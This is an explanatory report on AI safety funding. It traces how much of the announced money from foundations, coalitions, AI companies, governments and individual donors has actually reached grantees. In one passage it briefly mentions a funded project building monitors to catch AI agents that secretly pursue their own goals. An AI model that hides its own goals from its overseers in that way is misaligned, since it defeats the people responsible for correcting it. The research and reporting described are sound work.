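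The Long-Term Future Fund does not usually announce a yearly target, so there is usually no announced total to compare with what it pays. Its grants are usually between $5,000 and $200,000. By mid-2026 it had gone a long time without a payout report, was reorganising, and was giving perhaps $3 million a year, less than in the past. Applicants faced possible delays, and for a researcher waiting for a $50,000 grant to replace a salary, a few months' delay may matter more than the fund's yearly total.

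### The Future of Life Institute's two large gifts

The Future of Life Institute gave most of its first large gift to research projects. In January 2015 it announced that Elon Musk was giving $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. By July it had chosen 37 projects from nearly 300 applications and awarded them about $7 million. Open Philanthropy supplied about $1.2 million of that, so about $5.8 million came from Musk.

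The institute kept about $4 million for later so that it could concentrate on the research that proved most promising. In 2018 it awarded about $2 million to ten more projects. If all of that came from Musk's gift, the two rounds used about $7.8 million of it, or 78%.

The other $2.2 million may have paid for administration, conferences or smaller grants. The 78% measures what the institute awarded, not what Musk paid, so it isn't evidence that he withheld money. Unlike his later promise to OpenAI, his gift to the institute was a stated sum from one donor to one charity, with an open competition to distribute it.

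The second gift was far larger and much harder to value. In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave the institute Shiba Inu tokens worth about $665 million at market prices. Shiba Inu is a joke cryptocurrency, and its creators had sent Buterin the tokens without being asked.

As with the OpenAI Foundation's shares, selling so large a holding would push down the price. Buterin has said that he expected the institute to raise only $10–25 million, and that it raised about $500 million. That is about three quarters of the headline value and at least twenty times what he had expected.

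| | Musk, 2015 | Buterin, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline value | $10 million | About $665 million |
| Cash realised | Up to $10 million | About $500 million |
| Grants that followed | About $7.8 million awarded | $25 million programme announced |

In July 2021 the institute announced a $25 million grant programme for reducing existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). That was about 5% of the cash from Buterin's tokens. The $25 million is a commitment to one programme, so it doesn't show how much the institute has paid in grants overall, and the institute has made other grants since.

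The low percentage does not mean the institute has defaulted either. Buterin's gift came without conditions, and a charity that suddenly receives decades' worth of income has good reason to invest some of it. Safety researchers were never due to receive the $665 million. The institute also runs its own campaigns and policy work, so much of the eventual spending will appear in its accounts as its own expenses, not as grants.

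### Too few grantmakers

Coefficient Giving attributes much of its unspent capacity to a staff shortage. In late 2025 its technical safety team had three grant investigators for a budget of over $140 million, or about $47 million each. Mendel wrote that the team had tripled in size over the previous year and that its grants had roughly tripled too. The team wanted to hire three or four more people but was not sure it could find them.

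The forecasts for 2026 increased the load across the field. The figures below are rough mid-year estimates from outside sources and count only AI safety work.

| Funder | Staff | Expected giving in 2026 | Giving per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 70 | $1 billion | $14 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | 13 | $350 million | $27 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2 | $250 million | $125 million |
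| Macroscopic Ventures | 8 | $100 million | $13 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 8 | $30 million | $4 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2 | $20 million | $10 million |

The last column is only a rough comparison of workloads, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary advisers for each round, and a single $160 million grant may take less work than fifty small ones.

*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff member's recruiting post from May 2026, argued that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year, and that a new recruit would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. The funder had extended its application deadline because too few people applied, and had closed an open call for proposals because its staff were busy creating new organisations.

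A commenter who had worked as a temporary adviser for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted this. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, including METR and Apollo Research, which also tests AI models. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's advisers spend a month or two on a round and then recommend millions of dollars. He asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same if that works.

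The staff member gave several reasons why a good organisation might still have a gap in its budget. It might want money from other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient. Its extra projects might be useful but fall below Coefficient's standard for cost-effectiveness. Coefficient might have funded it recently and not have time to reassess it, or its renewal might be waiting in a queue. A large grant might also have been approved already without outsiders knowing.

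Only the queue and the lack of time to reassess result from staff shortages. When Coefficient rejects a project for falling below its standard, it chooses to keep the money for something better, and having more grantmakers would not necessarily change that decision. Some of the billions said to be available for AI safety are therefore being held for projects that do not exist yet. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient's staff blame many of the field's gaps on a lack of promising applications.

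Hiring is difficult partly because good technical grantmakers could usually succeed as researchers, and many prefer research. AI companies can also pay them millions of dollars a year. Coefficient was considering higher salaries in 2026 and planned to add about 70 staff across all its causes.

Coefficient also found ways to move more money per person. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. By its own count, most of the catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million it has ever made date from 2026.

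The earlier procedure seems to have been part of the bottleneck, because commitments nearly tripled in a year when Coefficient still called staff time its main limit. But faster approval gives investigators less time, so they may miss problems, and a poor $160 million grant would be much harder to recover from than a poor $500,000 one.

### Slow and staged payment

Choosing grantees causes only part of the delay. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy planned to answer a 300-word first application within two weeks and to reach a decision about two months after the application. It would pay only after legal due diligence, a check that the recipient can lawfully take and use the money.

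The later version in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) counts the two months from when the funder receives the full proposal. Suppose a researcher applied on the closing date, 15 April, got an invitation two weeks later and spent a month writing the proposal. The decision would come in mid-June under the first wording and in late July under the second. In both cases, payment would follow the legal checks. Late applicants had to expect even slower replies, because most of the staff had moved on to other stages.

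None of this would make the funder late under its own terms, because it described both periods as targets and set no payment date. A researcher who resigned from a job after reading that $40 million was available could still go several months without income.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund deals with the same problem by paying some money early. A full round takes six to eight months, and the fund makes the main payments after announcing the results, but most organisations that win a speculation grant receive it within a month of approval. In 2025 these early grants were often a small part of the final sum. The fund recommended $1,133,000 for Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Of this, $205,000 was an early grant and $928,000 was a matching pledge.

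Grantees' own announcements can hide these stages. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports the funding that the research group FAR.AI secured in 2025, accurately calling it "commitments", and names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $919,000, but $719,000 of that depended on donations from others, so at least that part of the $30 million was not cash in hand.

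Paying in stages protects a funder if a project fails, and it can help a grantee plan several years ahead. But it also puts later payments at risk if the donor's fortune shrinks. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. If so, a crash in AI share prices could reduce the money available for several funders' later payments at once, even though the funders make their decisions separately.

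## What came of funds announced by companies, coalitions and governments?

Of the joint and corporate funds announced since 2023, small ones dedicated to safety research have the clearest records. The AI Safety Fund has distributed about three quarters of its $12 million, and about half of OpenAI's $10 million for "superalignment" research appears in a tax return. The three largest joint announcements, from two coalitions of American foundations and a partnership launched in Paris, total $1.1 billion. Most of that money was not meant for safety research, and public records link very little of it to particular grants.

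### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their joint industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the initial commitment at over $10 million and named four outside donors: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Earlier that year, the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report flaws in their models, and they described the fund as an important part of keeping that promise.

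The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund at first. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, Meridian was awarding the first grants in April 2024 to researchers it had approached. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists $4 million for 12 recipients in that round and more than $5.2 million for 11 recipients in November 2025.

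The second round took about a year. Meridian invited proposals in late 2024, then announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* states that the 11 grantees "have received" the money, which is better evidence of payment than a list of awards. They were chosen from more than 100 proposals. Among the grantees, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and the California Institute of Technology is working on ways to detect biological threats. All of the fund's money is for safety research.

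The two rounds total about $9.2 million, or 77% of the $12 million that the Frontier Model Forum now gives as the fund's size. The Forum's executive director wrote that the fund had allocated "more than $10m" to research, at least $0.8 million more than the two rounds' total. Smaller grants that the Forum did not list could explain the difference. In August 2026 the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still mentioned remaining money, intended for narrow projects on urgent problems. At most about $2.8 million was left, and less if Meridian's running costs came out of the fund. The donors had set no deadline for spending it.

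Meridian was holding the fund's money, so the Forum's own tax return could make the fund look empty. For July 2023 to June 2024, Siviq lists the Forum as having $2 million in membership dues, no contributions and no grants.

Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a fundraising page that reproduces OpenAI's reported grants, lists $1 million from OpenAI's nonprofit to Meridian Prime for the AI Safety Fund. If each of the other three companies gave the same amount, the outside donors supplied two thirds of the $12 million. But the companies may have given more from their corporate budgets, which they don't have to itemise in public. The records also don't show whether Tallinn and Schmidt increased their giving or moved money they would have given to other safety work.

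### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for research on keeping AI systems safe once they are more capable than people. Kindora's list includes 14 grants with that label, worth $4,927,000 in total. The largest, $950,000 each, went to Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley.

These grants almost certainly belong to 2024, although Kindora dates them to 2025. The grants it lists for 2025 total $7,610,333, exactly what OpenAI reported for 2024. Superalignment research therefore accounted for 65% of the nonprofit's grants in 2024.

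The other $5.1 million is harder to trace. The nonprofit gave about $41 million in 2025, but $40.5 million of that went to community groups, so little of it could have gone to the rest of the programme. Its 2024 return also lists no grants over $5,000 to individuals or foreign organisations. If OpenAI supported graduate students or laboratories abroad, the money must have come from another payer, most likely the company. OpenAI may have paid the full $10 million, but only 49% of it can be traced.

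The 2024 return also shows that the traceable half came mainly from the nonprofit's savings. The nonprofit received $4,433 in gifts that year, and its total assets fell from $22.7 million to $14.7 million. It had received about $5 million in gifts in 2023, but the return does not show who gave the money or why. The grants were new money for the researchers, but they may not have cost the company anything in 2024.

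### The Alignment Project

The British government's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a research fund that the government launched in July 2025 with £15 million. OpenAI later committed $7.5 million (£5.6 million), which brought the total to more than £27 million, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. OpenAI's share is about 21%. OpenAI said its contribution would let the fund support more projects without influencing which ones it chose. The money is therefore new to this fund, although OpenAI might otherwise have spent it on other safety grants.

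The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries. UK AISI has published a list of the recipients, who work in fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One is LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is developing a system called Scientist AI that is meant to estimate how reliable its information is and to make its reasoning easier for people to inspect.

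The £27 million is the size of the fund, not the amount the 60 projects received. Dividing all of it among them would give an average grant of about £450,000. The real average is probably lower, because the fund also has to pay for a second round, due to open in summer 2026. All of the research is on alignment, so the fund is the largest of the three that are clearly for AI safety.

### How a coalition of foundations reaches a total

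A coalition can announce a large sum without collecting any money. Each member estimates how much it will give to a shared cause over some period, and the announced sum is the total of those estimates. The members hold their own money, choose their own grantees and count their own grants. Some coalitions also ask members to contribute to a pooled fund, which is often much smaller than the announced total.

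In November 2023 the White House (2023) announced that ten foundations had "collectively committed more than $200 million" to priorities set out by Vice President Kamala Harris. They included the Ford, MacArthur and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and Open Society Foundations. In a joint statement, the MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, the ten committed to "leveraging and aligning grantmaking".

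The ten foundations were coordinating separate grant programmes rather than creating a single fund that researchers could apply to. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023) would have given some readers a different impression, because its title described the money as pooled and it listed the sum among "notable new grant awards".

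At least some of the money came from existing programmes. Cino and Perkins (2023) wrote in *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation* that the Heising-Simons Foundation had joined as part of its grantmaking on the effects of technology. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* reported that members had already begun to distribute grants. The MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* (2023) described the initiative as a way to align the members' giving with Harris's framework. The foundations were open about this, but they did not publish how much of the $200 million was new.

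Working out how much of the money is new would require knowing what each foundation would have given without the coalition. Suppose a foundation already gives $6 million a year to work on technology and society, and promises $50 million over five years. If it would have continued at the old rate, $30 million of the promise is existing giving under a new name, and only $20 million is new. The relabelled money still reaches grantees, but a field that plans for an extra $50 million will be $30 million short.

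No single body has to report whether such a coalition paid. A private foundation lists its grants on its Form 990-PF, but the form has no field for a coalition. An outsider could find a Ford Foundation grant to an AI policy group without knowing whether Ford counted it towards the $200 million. The ten foundations planned to meet others in 2024 to "take stock of progress", but they don't appear to have published a joint list of grants.

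The best lead on what came of the group's joint pledge is a $30 million AI fund from Omidyar Network. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, cited Axios in describing Omidyar as the first member of the group to launch its fund. If the whole $30 million counted toward the pledge, it would be at most 15% of the total. But the $30 million was also an announced sum, so it is not evidence of payment.

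The foundations mostly prioritized protecting democracy and civil rights, helping workers adapt, and using AI in health and education. The Chronicle's summary also mentioned misuse, national security and global standards. Some of that could overlap with AI safety, but the foundations gave no separate figure for safety funding.

### Humanity AI's $500 million

In October 2025 ten foundations announced Humanity AI, which they described as a five-year, $500 million initiative. The MacArthur Foundation said members would make "aligned" grants from their own programmes and contribute to a pooled fund. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors would manage the pool as its fiscal sponsor, meaning a charity that holds money and handles administration for a project. The members did not say how much of the $500 million would go through the pool.

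The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* described the first round of grants from Humanity AI, a pooled fund, in May 2026. Of the headline figure, $8 million (44%) was for recipients already chosen, and the other $10 million was for an open call that had not started. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project, led by the research institute Data & Society, that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI.

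Almeida (2026) reported in February that MacArthur had separately made $10 million in aligned grants, including $2 million to the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The pooled fund later gave the institute $500,000. If MacArthur's grant total also includes its payments into the pool, adding that total to the pool's awards would count some money twice.

Assuming no double counting, the pool's $8 million and MacArthur's $10 million add up to $18 million, or 3.6% of the total after seven months. Spending at an even pace would have required about $58 million by then, but the coalition never promised an even pace. The other nine members may also have made aligned grants that nobody has added up. The 3.6% is therefore only the share that outsiders can trace, and more than four of the five years remain.

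Very little of the traceable money is for preventing catastrophic harm from AI. Humanity AI's five areas are democracy, education, culture, work and security, and its examples of security include driverless cars and automated credit decisions. Its first grants support journalists, civil rights groups and colleges. The grants closest to AI safety as defined here, to the Council on Foreign Relations and Partnership on AI, total $1 million.

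### Current AI's $400 million

France launched Current AI, a partnership to build AI for public use, at its AI Action Summit in February 2025. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) described the partnership as a "$400 million investment" by the French government, other governments, foundations and companies. Fortune (2025) called the same sum an "initial endowment".

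The two descriptions imply different rates of spending. A partnership that treated the $400 million as an endowment and spent 5% a year would have about $20 million a year for grants, while one that spent the full sum over five years would have $80 million a year. Neither description gives a payment schedule, so an outsider can't tell how much should have reached projects by now.

Fortune also reported a goal of raising $2.5 billion over five years, but nobody had promised the remaining $2.1 billion. Fortune noted that the partnership had divided its companies into "core partners", such as Google and Salesforce, and "supporters", such as Hugging Face, and inferred that supporters had committed less. The labels do not show how much any company gave, or whether it gave cash.

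In 2026 The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reported that Current AI had "just started spending". A slow start is not surprising, since a new organisation has to hire staff and choose projects first. Its $400 million is for public datasets, open-source tools and AI that works in more languages. These may be good uses, but they are AI for good, so the money does not belong in a total for safety research.

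Adding Current AI's pledges to those of the two American coalitions may also count some money more than once. Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard belong to both the 2023 group and Humanity AI. MacArthur also funds Current AI, as does the AI Collaborative, part of Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. A MacArthur grant in 2026 could plausibly count towards more than one of these totals, so the $1.1 billion is an upper limit on what the three groups have promised together.

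### Computing power and credits

Companies can also give computing power or credits for their own products. Credits are useful to safety researchers because universities often can't afford experiments on large models. When the British government launched the Alignment Project, it offered up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services alongside cash grants. If the fund's £27 million includes those credits, the cash part could be as low as £22 million.

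Companies price credits at what a customer would pay, which is usually more than the service costs them to provide. If a company has spare computers, its only substantial cost may be electricity. The value to the recipient depends on how much computing it needs. A laboratory that needs $200,000 for a researcher's salary and $100,000 for computing can use only a third of a $300,000 gift of credits. Credits may also expire before the laboratory uses them, so it may use less than it was awarded even when the company keeps its promise.

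Wording such as "up to" adds more uncertainty. Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that OpenAI would give 14 projects on AI's effects on society and the economy a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million more. Each project would therefore receive an average of about $71,000, or up to twice that if OpenAI gives the full additional amount.

OpenAI has not said how much of its $1 billion for cyberdefence is cash, which is the same problem on a much larger scale. The OpenAI Foundation separately plans to give at least $1 billion in grants, as Fortune reported in March.

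### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The promise covered four years and was probably worth far more than $10 million. OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to lead the work. Although this was an internal budget decision rather than a gift, OpenAI was telling researchers, as a donor does with a pledge, that they would have the resources they needed.

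The promise was hard to measure because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured or how it would spread the 20% over the four years. The team could have received a quarter of it each year, or most of it at the end. The amount was also fixed in July 2023, while the company kept growing. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the promised amount would equal about 2% of the total after two years.

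Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to the 20% of compute it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. That summer he wrote that it was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This may be a larger promise, because it is no longer limited to computing power secured by 2023, but it also covers much more work. For example, testing a product before release could count towards it, but would not help researchers solve the long-term problem that the original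 promise was about.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still provide the full amount. If Fortune's sources are right, though, the team OpenAI set up to do the work never got the computing power it expected. OpenAI has published neither its total computing power nor the share used for safety, so outsiders cannot check either version of the promise.

### What outsiders can trace

The table gives each sum at its latest known stage. An untraced sum may have been paid, may not be due yet, or may never have been new money.

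| Promise | Announced | Traceable | Untraced or unspent | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10m in October 2023, later $12m | About $9.2m distributed by December 2025 | About $2.8m | Safety research |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10m, December 2023 | $4.9m in grants in 2024 | $5.1m | Safety research |
| Ten foundations with the US vice president | Over $200m, November 2023 | One member's $30m fund, payments unknown | At least $170m | Social effects and governance of AI |
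| Current AI | $400m, February 2025 | Spending began by 2026, amount unknown | Up to $400m | AI for good |
| Humanity AI | $500m over five years, October 2025 | About $18m awarded by May 2026 | About $482m, with no yearly schedule | Social effects of AI |
| Alignment Project | £15m in July 2025, over £27m in 2026 | 60 projects chosen, amount paid unknown | Up to £27m, including money for a second round | Safety research |
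| OpenAI's cyberdefence support | $1bn, September 2026 | No cash figure | Up to $1bn, partly in products and services | Cybersecurity |
| OpenAI's computing power for alignment | 20% of the amount secured by July 2023, over four years | No published figures | The full amount, due by July 2027 | Safety research |

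## What are donors' pledges of their personal wealth worth?

The seven co-founders of Anthropic have made the largest pledge that might benefit AI safety: to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price Anthropic set for its stock market listing in November 2026. They have not committed to dates or recipients, and they can withdraw the pledge at any time.

### What Anthropic's founders promised

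Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a January 2026 essay that all the company's co-founders would donate "80% of our wealth", according to NDTV. Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that each founder was worth about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion.

In October Anthropic repeated the pledge in the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) quotes the new wording, which covers 80% of the founders' "personal equity in Anthropic". This is narrower than 80% of their wealth because it excludes houses, cash and other investments. The pledges are also voluntary and revocable, according to the filing.

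| Date in 2026 | Basis of the estimate | Value of the 80% |
|---|---|---|
| January | Forbes estimates of the founders' wealth | $21 billion |
| October | Last private share price, about $59 | $79 billion |
| 18 November | Listing price, $83 | $112 billion |
| 19 November | First public trade, $111.50 | $151 billion |
| 23 November | Closing price, $87.64 | $118 billion |

The pledge's value therefore grew more than fivefold in ten months, although no one gave anything during that time. The last four rows are based on the assumption that the founders still hold all of their roughly 1.69 billion shares.

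It is also unclear which shares the 80% applies to. Jack Clark, one of the founders, was worth an estimated $23.3 billion after the listing (Lake 2026, *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*). If all of that is Anthropic stock, 80% of it is about $18.6 billion. But he could also say he kept the pledge if he first sold a quarter of his shares for his own use and then gave away 80% of the rest, in which case charities would get about $14 billion.

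Anthropic's founders can give away most of their shares without losing control of the company, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, whose influence partly depends on its stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The founders hold it through a jointly owned company, and each can stay in that company by keeping 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing.

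### What employees and the company have added

Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme. The company adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges.

TechCrunch estimated that, at a share price of $95, employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock and the company's match would add about $53 billion. That is an average match of 2.3 to 1. If the estimate is right, employees with the three-to-one match pledged about two thirds of the stock.

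Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into its Public Benefit Fund. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic still controls the shares. The fund could give to nonprofits or directly pay groups of people, such as workers affected by AI. Anthropic may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half from a set starting point. It has not announced when the fund will make grants.

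| Source of money | Value at $87.64 a share | Can the donor take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $118 billion | Yes |
| Employees' pledges | $21 billion | Not after the shares enter a donor-advised fund; before that, it depends on the programme's terms |
| Company match | $49 billion | Depends on the programme's terms |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic still owns the fund |

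The last three rows add up to about $144 billion. The $156 billion for charity reported in headlines covers the same three items at the earlier share price of $95 and excludes the founders' pledge. Adding the $112 billion to the $156 billion would combine values at two different share prices.

It is hard to tell how much of the employees' $21 billion has reached donor-advised funds. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. According to an unconfirmed estimate, employees' funds raised about $250 million in cash from a private share sale in early 2026, roughly 1% of what the employees' pledges were worth in November.

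Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed investors before the listing included a large non-cash expense connected with this giving. Such an expense can reduce the company's reported profit even if no charity has received money.

By late November, much smaller sums had reached recipients, and they came from Anthropic itself. The company pledged $50 million to a donor-advised fund for nonprofits in the San Francisco area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank and three other local causes. It also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Of these payments, this one is the most closely related to AI safety, but it is political spending and does not count towards the founders' 80% pledge.

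Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, have gone further with their Anthropic stake. A spokesperson said they moved it into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. They did not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check when it makes grants, but a completed gift of this kind is normally irrevocable.

### How much could reach AI safety by the end of 2027?

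A lock-up bars most Anthropic shareholders from selling their shares for up to 180 days, until about 17 May 2027. The founders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days, until 18 November 2027, although they can sell some shares around the 180-day mark. Both periods could end sooner, depending on when Anthropic publishes certain quarterly results.

If Anthropic had listed six months later, the founders' lock-up could have lasted until May 2028, and they might have been able to donate only the shares released early by the end of 2027.

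The founders have not said how much of their giving is for AI safety. Amodei's essay linked the pledge to the concentration of wealth. Pollard mentioned that people working on global health and animal welfare, among other causes, hope for money from Anthropic's staff. He also reported that, according to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder would soon donate to a US government savings programme for children. But Anthropic calls safety central to its purpose, so it would be surprising if the founders gave the field nothing.

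The example below covers the founders' pledge only. Its percentages are assumptions, not forecasts, and it counts only money that reaches those who will do the work.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $43.82 | $87.64 | $131.46 |
| Value of the pledged shares | $59 billion | $118 billion | $178 billion |
| Part paid to final recipients by the end of 2027 | 2% | 10% | 25% |
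| Part of those payments for AI safety | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Money for AI safety | $59 million | $1.8 billion | $13.3 billion |

The high result is about 225 times the low one. The share price accounts for a factor of three, the speed of giving for 12.5 and the choice of cause for six. Under these assumptions, the share price has the smallest effect of the three, although news reports mostly follow it.

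The middle result would exceed the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving was on track to commit to AI safety in 2026. The high result looks implausible, mainly because the money would have to move so quickly. The founders would have to give away about 338 million shares, roughly a third of the 980 million that Anthropic sold in its record-breaking listing. Recipients or their funds would then have to sell most of those shares within weeks of the main lock-up ending. Safety organisations would also struggle to spend that much money so quickly. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

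The result could also be zero, because the founders may give nothing to AI safety before 2028 without breaking their pledge.

### Tallinn's yearly minimum

Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, made a pledge that is much easier to check. Tallinn (2020), in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, announced a concrete commitment for 2020 to 2024. His later reports calculate the minimum from the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network:

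**Minimum endpoint grants for the year = 20,000 × the lowest price of one ether that year**

He counted only endpoint grants, so moving $50 million into a donor-advised fund would have added nothing to his total until the fund made grants.

| Year | Lowest ether price | Promised minimum | Reported endpoint grants | Reported as a share of promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4 million | $22 million | 153% |
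| 2024 | $2,100 | $42 million | $51 million | 121% |

The 2021 figures come from *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022), and the 2024 figures come from *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025). The $51 million excludes $2 million Tallinn spent on administration and software for philanthropy. When he described his giving in early 2025, he separated new grants from 2024 grants that had been "slow to disburse".

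Using the year's lowest price made the promise easier to keep. If ether had fallen by half in March and recovered by December, the minimum for the whole year would still have been halved. Nobody could know the exact minimum until the year ended, but it could not exceed 20,000 times the lowest price so far. It didn't protect grantees from a crash in ether, because it would have fallen with the price.

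Still, anyone with a price chart could calculate what Tallinn owed under his own rule. Anthropic's founders could make a similar joint promise, such as yearly endpoint grants worth 100 million shares at the year's lowest price. At $87.64 a share, that would be about $8.8 billion a year, and the pledged shares would last more than 13 years. They could also set a minimum percentage for AI safety.

Tallinn's pledge has ended, but he has continued to give. By April 2025 he had made more than $4 million in new endpoint grants and pledged at least $10 million to that year's Survival and Flourishing Fund round.

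### How often do billionaires keep such pledges?

The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, offers a rough comparison. Its members promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. By July 2025, 256 individuals, couples and families had signed, including 194 from the United States, according to the Institute for Policy Studies (2025), a progressive American think tank.

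The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) examined what the signers had done. It counted each couple or family that signed together as one signer, and it published its data. Its best-known results concern the 57 American signers from 2010.

Of those, 22 had died, and eight of the 22 (36%) had met the pledge. Only Chuck Feeney gave away his whole fortune before he died, according to The NonProfit Times' *Nearly All Giving Pledge Dollars Go To Donors’ Private Foundations*. The report found that John and Laura Arnold were the only living signers from 2010 who had already given away at least half of their wealth. InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett’s Giving Pledge is 15 years old* put their giving at $4.76 billion and their remaining wealth at $2.93 billion, so they had given away about 62% of the total.

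The low figure for living signers is weak evidence of broken promises, since they can still give at death. The 36% rate for signers who have died is a better measure, but it is based on only 22 cases. Four more signers meeting the pledge would have raised it to 55%. Some may have left money to relatives who will give it away later, or to charities that were still waiting for the estate to pay.

The report's method can also miss gifts made anonymously or through a donor-advised fund that doesn't publish who supplied the money. Estimates of private fortunes are uncertain too, and an error in an estimate changes the calculated percentage given even if every gift is known.

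Rising share prices can also make a calculation like the one for the Arnolds misleading. Suppose a donor with $10 billion gives away $6 billion at once and keeps $4 billion. The report found that the 32 original American signers who were still billionaires had become 283% wealthier since signing. If the remaining $4 billion grew by the same percentage, it would become about $15.3 billion. The $6 billion would then be only 28% of the donor's gifts and remaining wealth combined, so the calculation would count the donor as falling short even though the donor had given away 60% of the original fortune.

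The method also favors donors by counting gifts to their own foundations. The Arnolds gave mostly to theirs. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) reported that foundations received almost 80% of the original signers' gifts. Some of that money may not have reached working charities for years, so a signer can meet the Giving Pledge without making a single grant to one.

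The report called the pledge "unfulfillable", but Chuck Collins, a co-author, told the Chronicle that the pledge should continue. eJewishPhilanthropy noted that the institute generally criticises the policies behind extreme wealth. The institute's politics are a reason to check the data, but they do not make the count of eight wrong.

This record is a reason to discount the Anthropic founders' $118 billion, but multiplying it by 36% would be falsely precise. The founders promised 80% of their wealth, rather than the Giving Pledge's 50%, and a donor who misses either target may still give billions. They are also much younger than most of the signers who have died, so they have more time to give or change their minds. Fortune (2025) reported that most members of the Giving Pledge were far richer than when they joined. If the founders' fortunes grow similarly, they could give more each year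 and still fall further behind 80%.

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects AI donors to move faster, because they see both great danger and great promise in the technology.

### When can a charity enforce a pledge?

Most public pledges of personal wealth are statements of intention that courts can't enforce. To have a legal claim, a charity usually needs to show that the donor made it a definite and legally binding promise.

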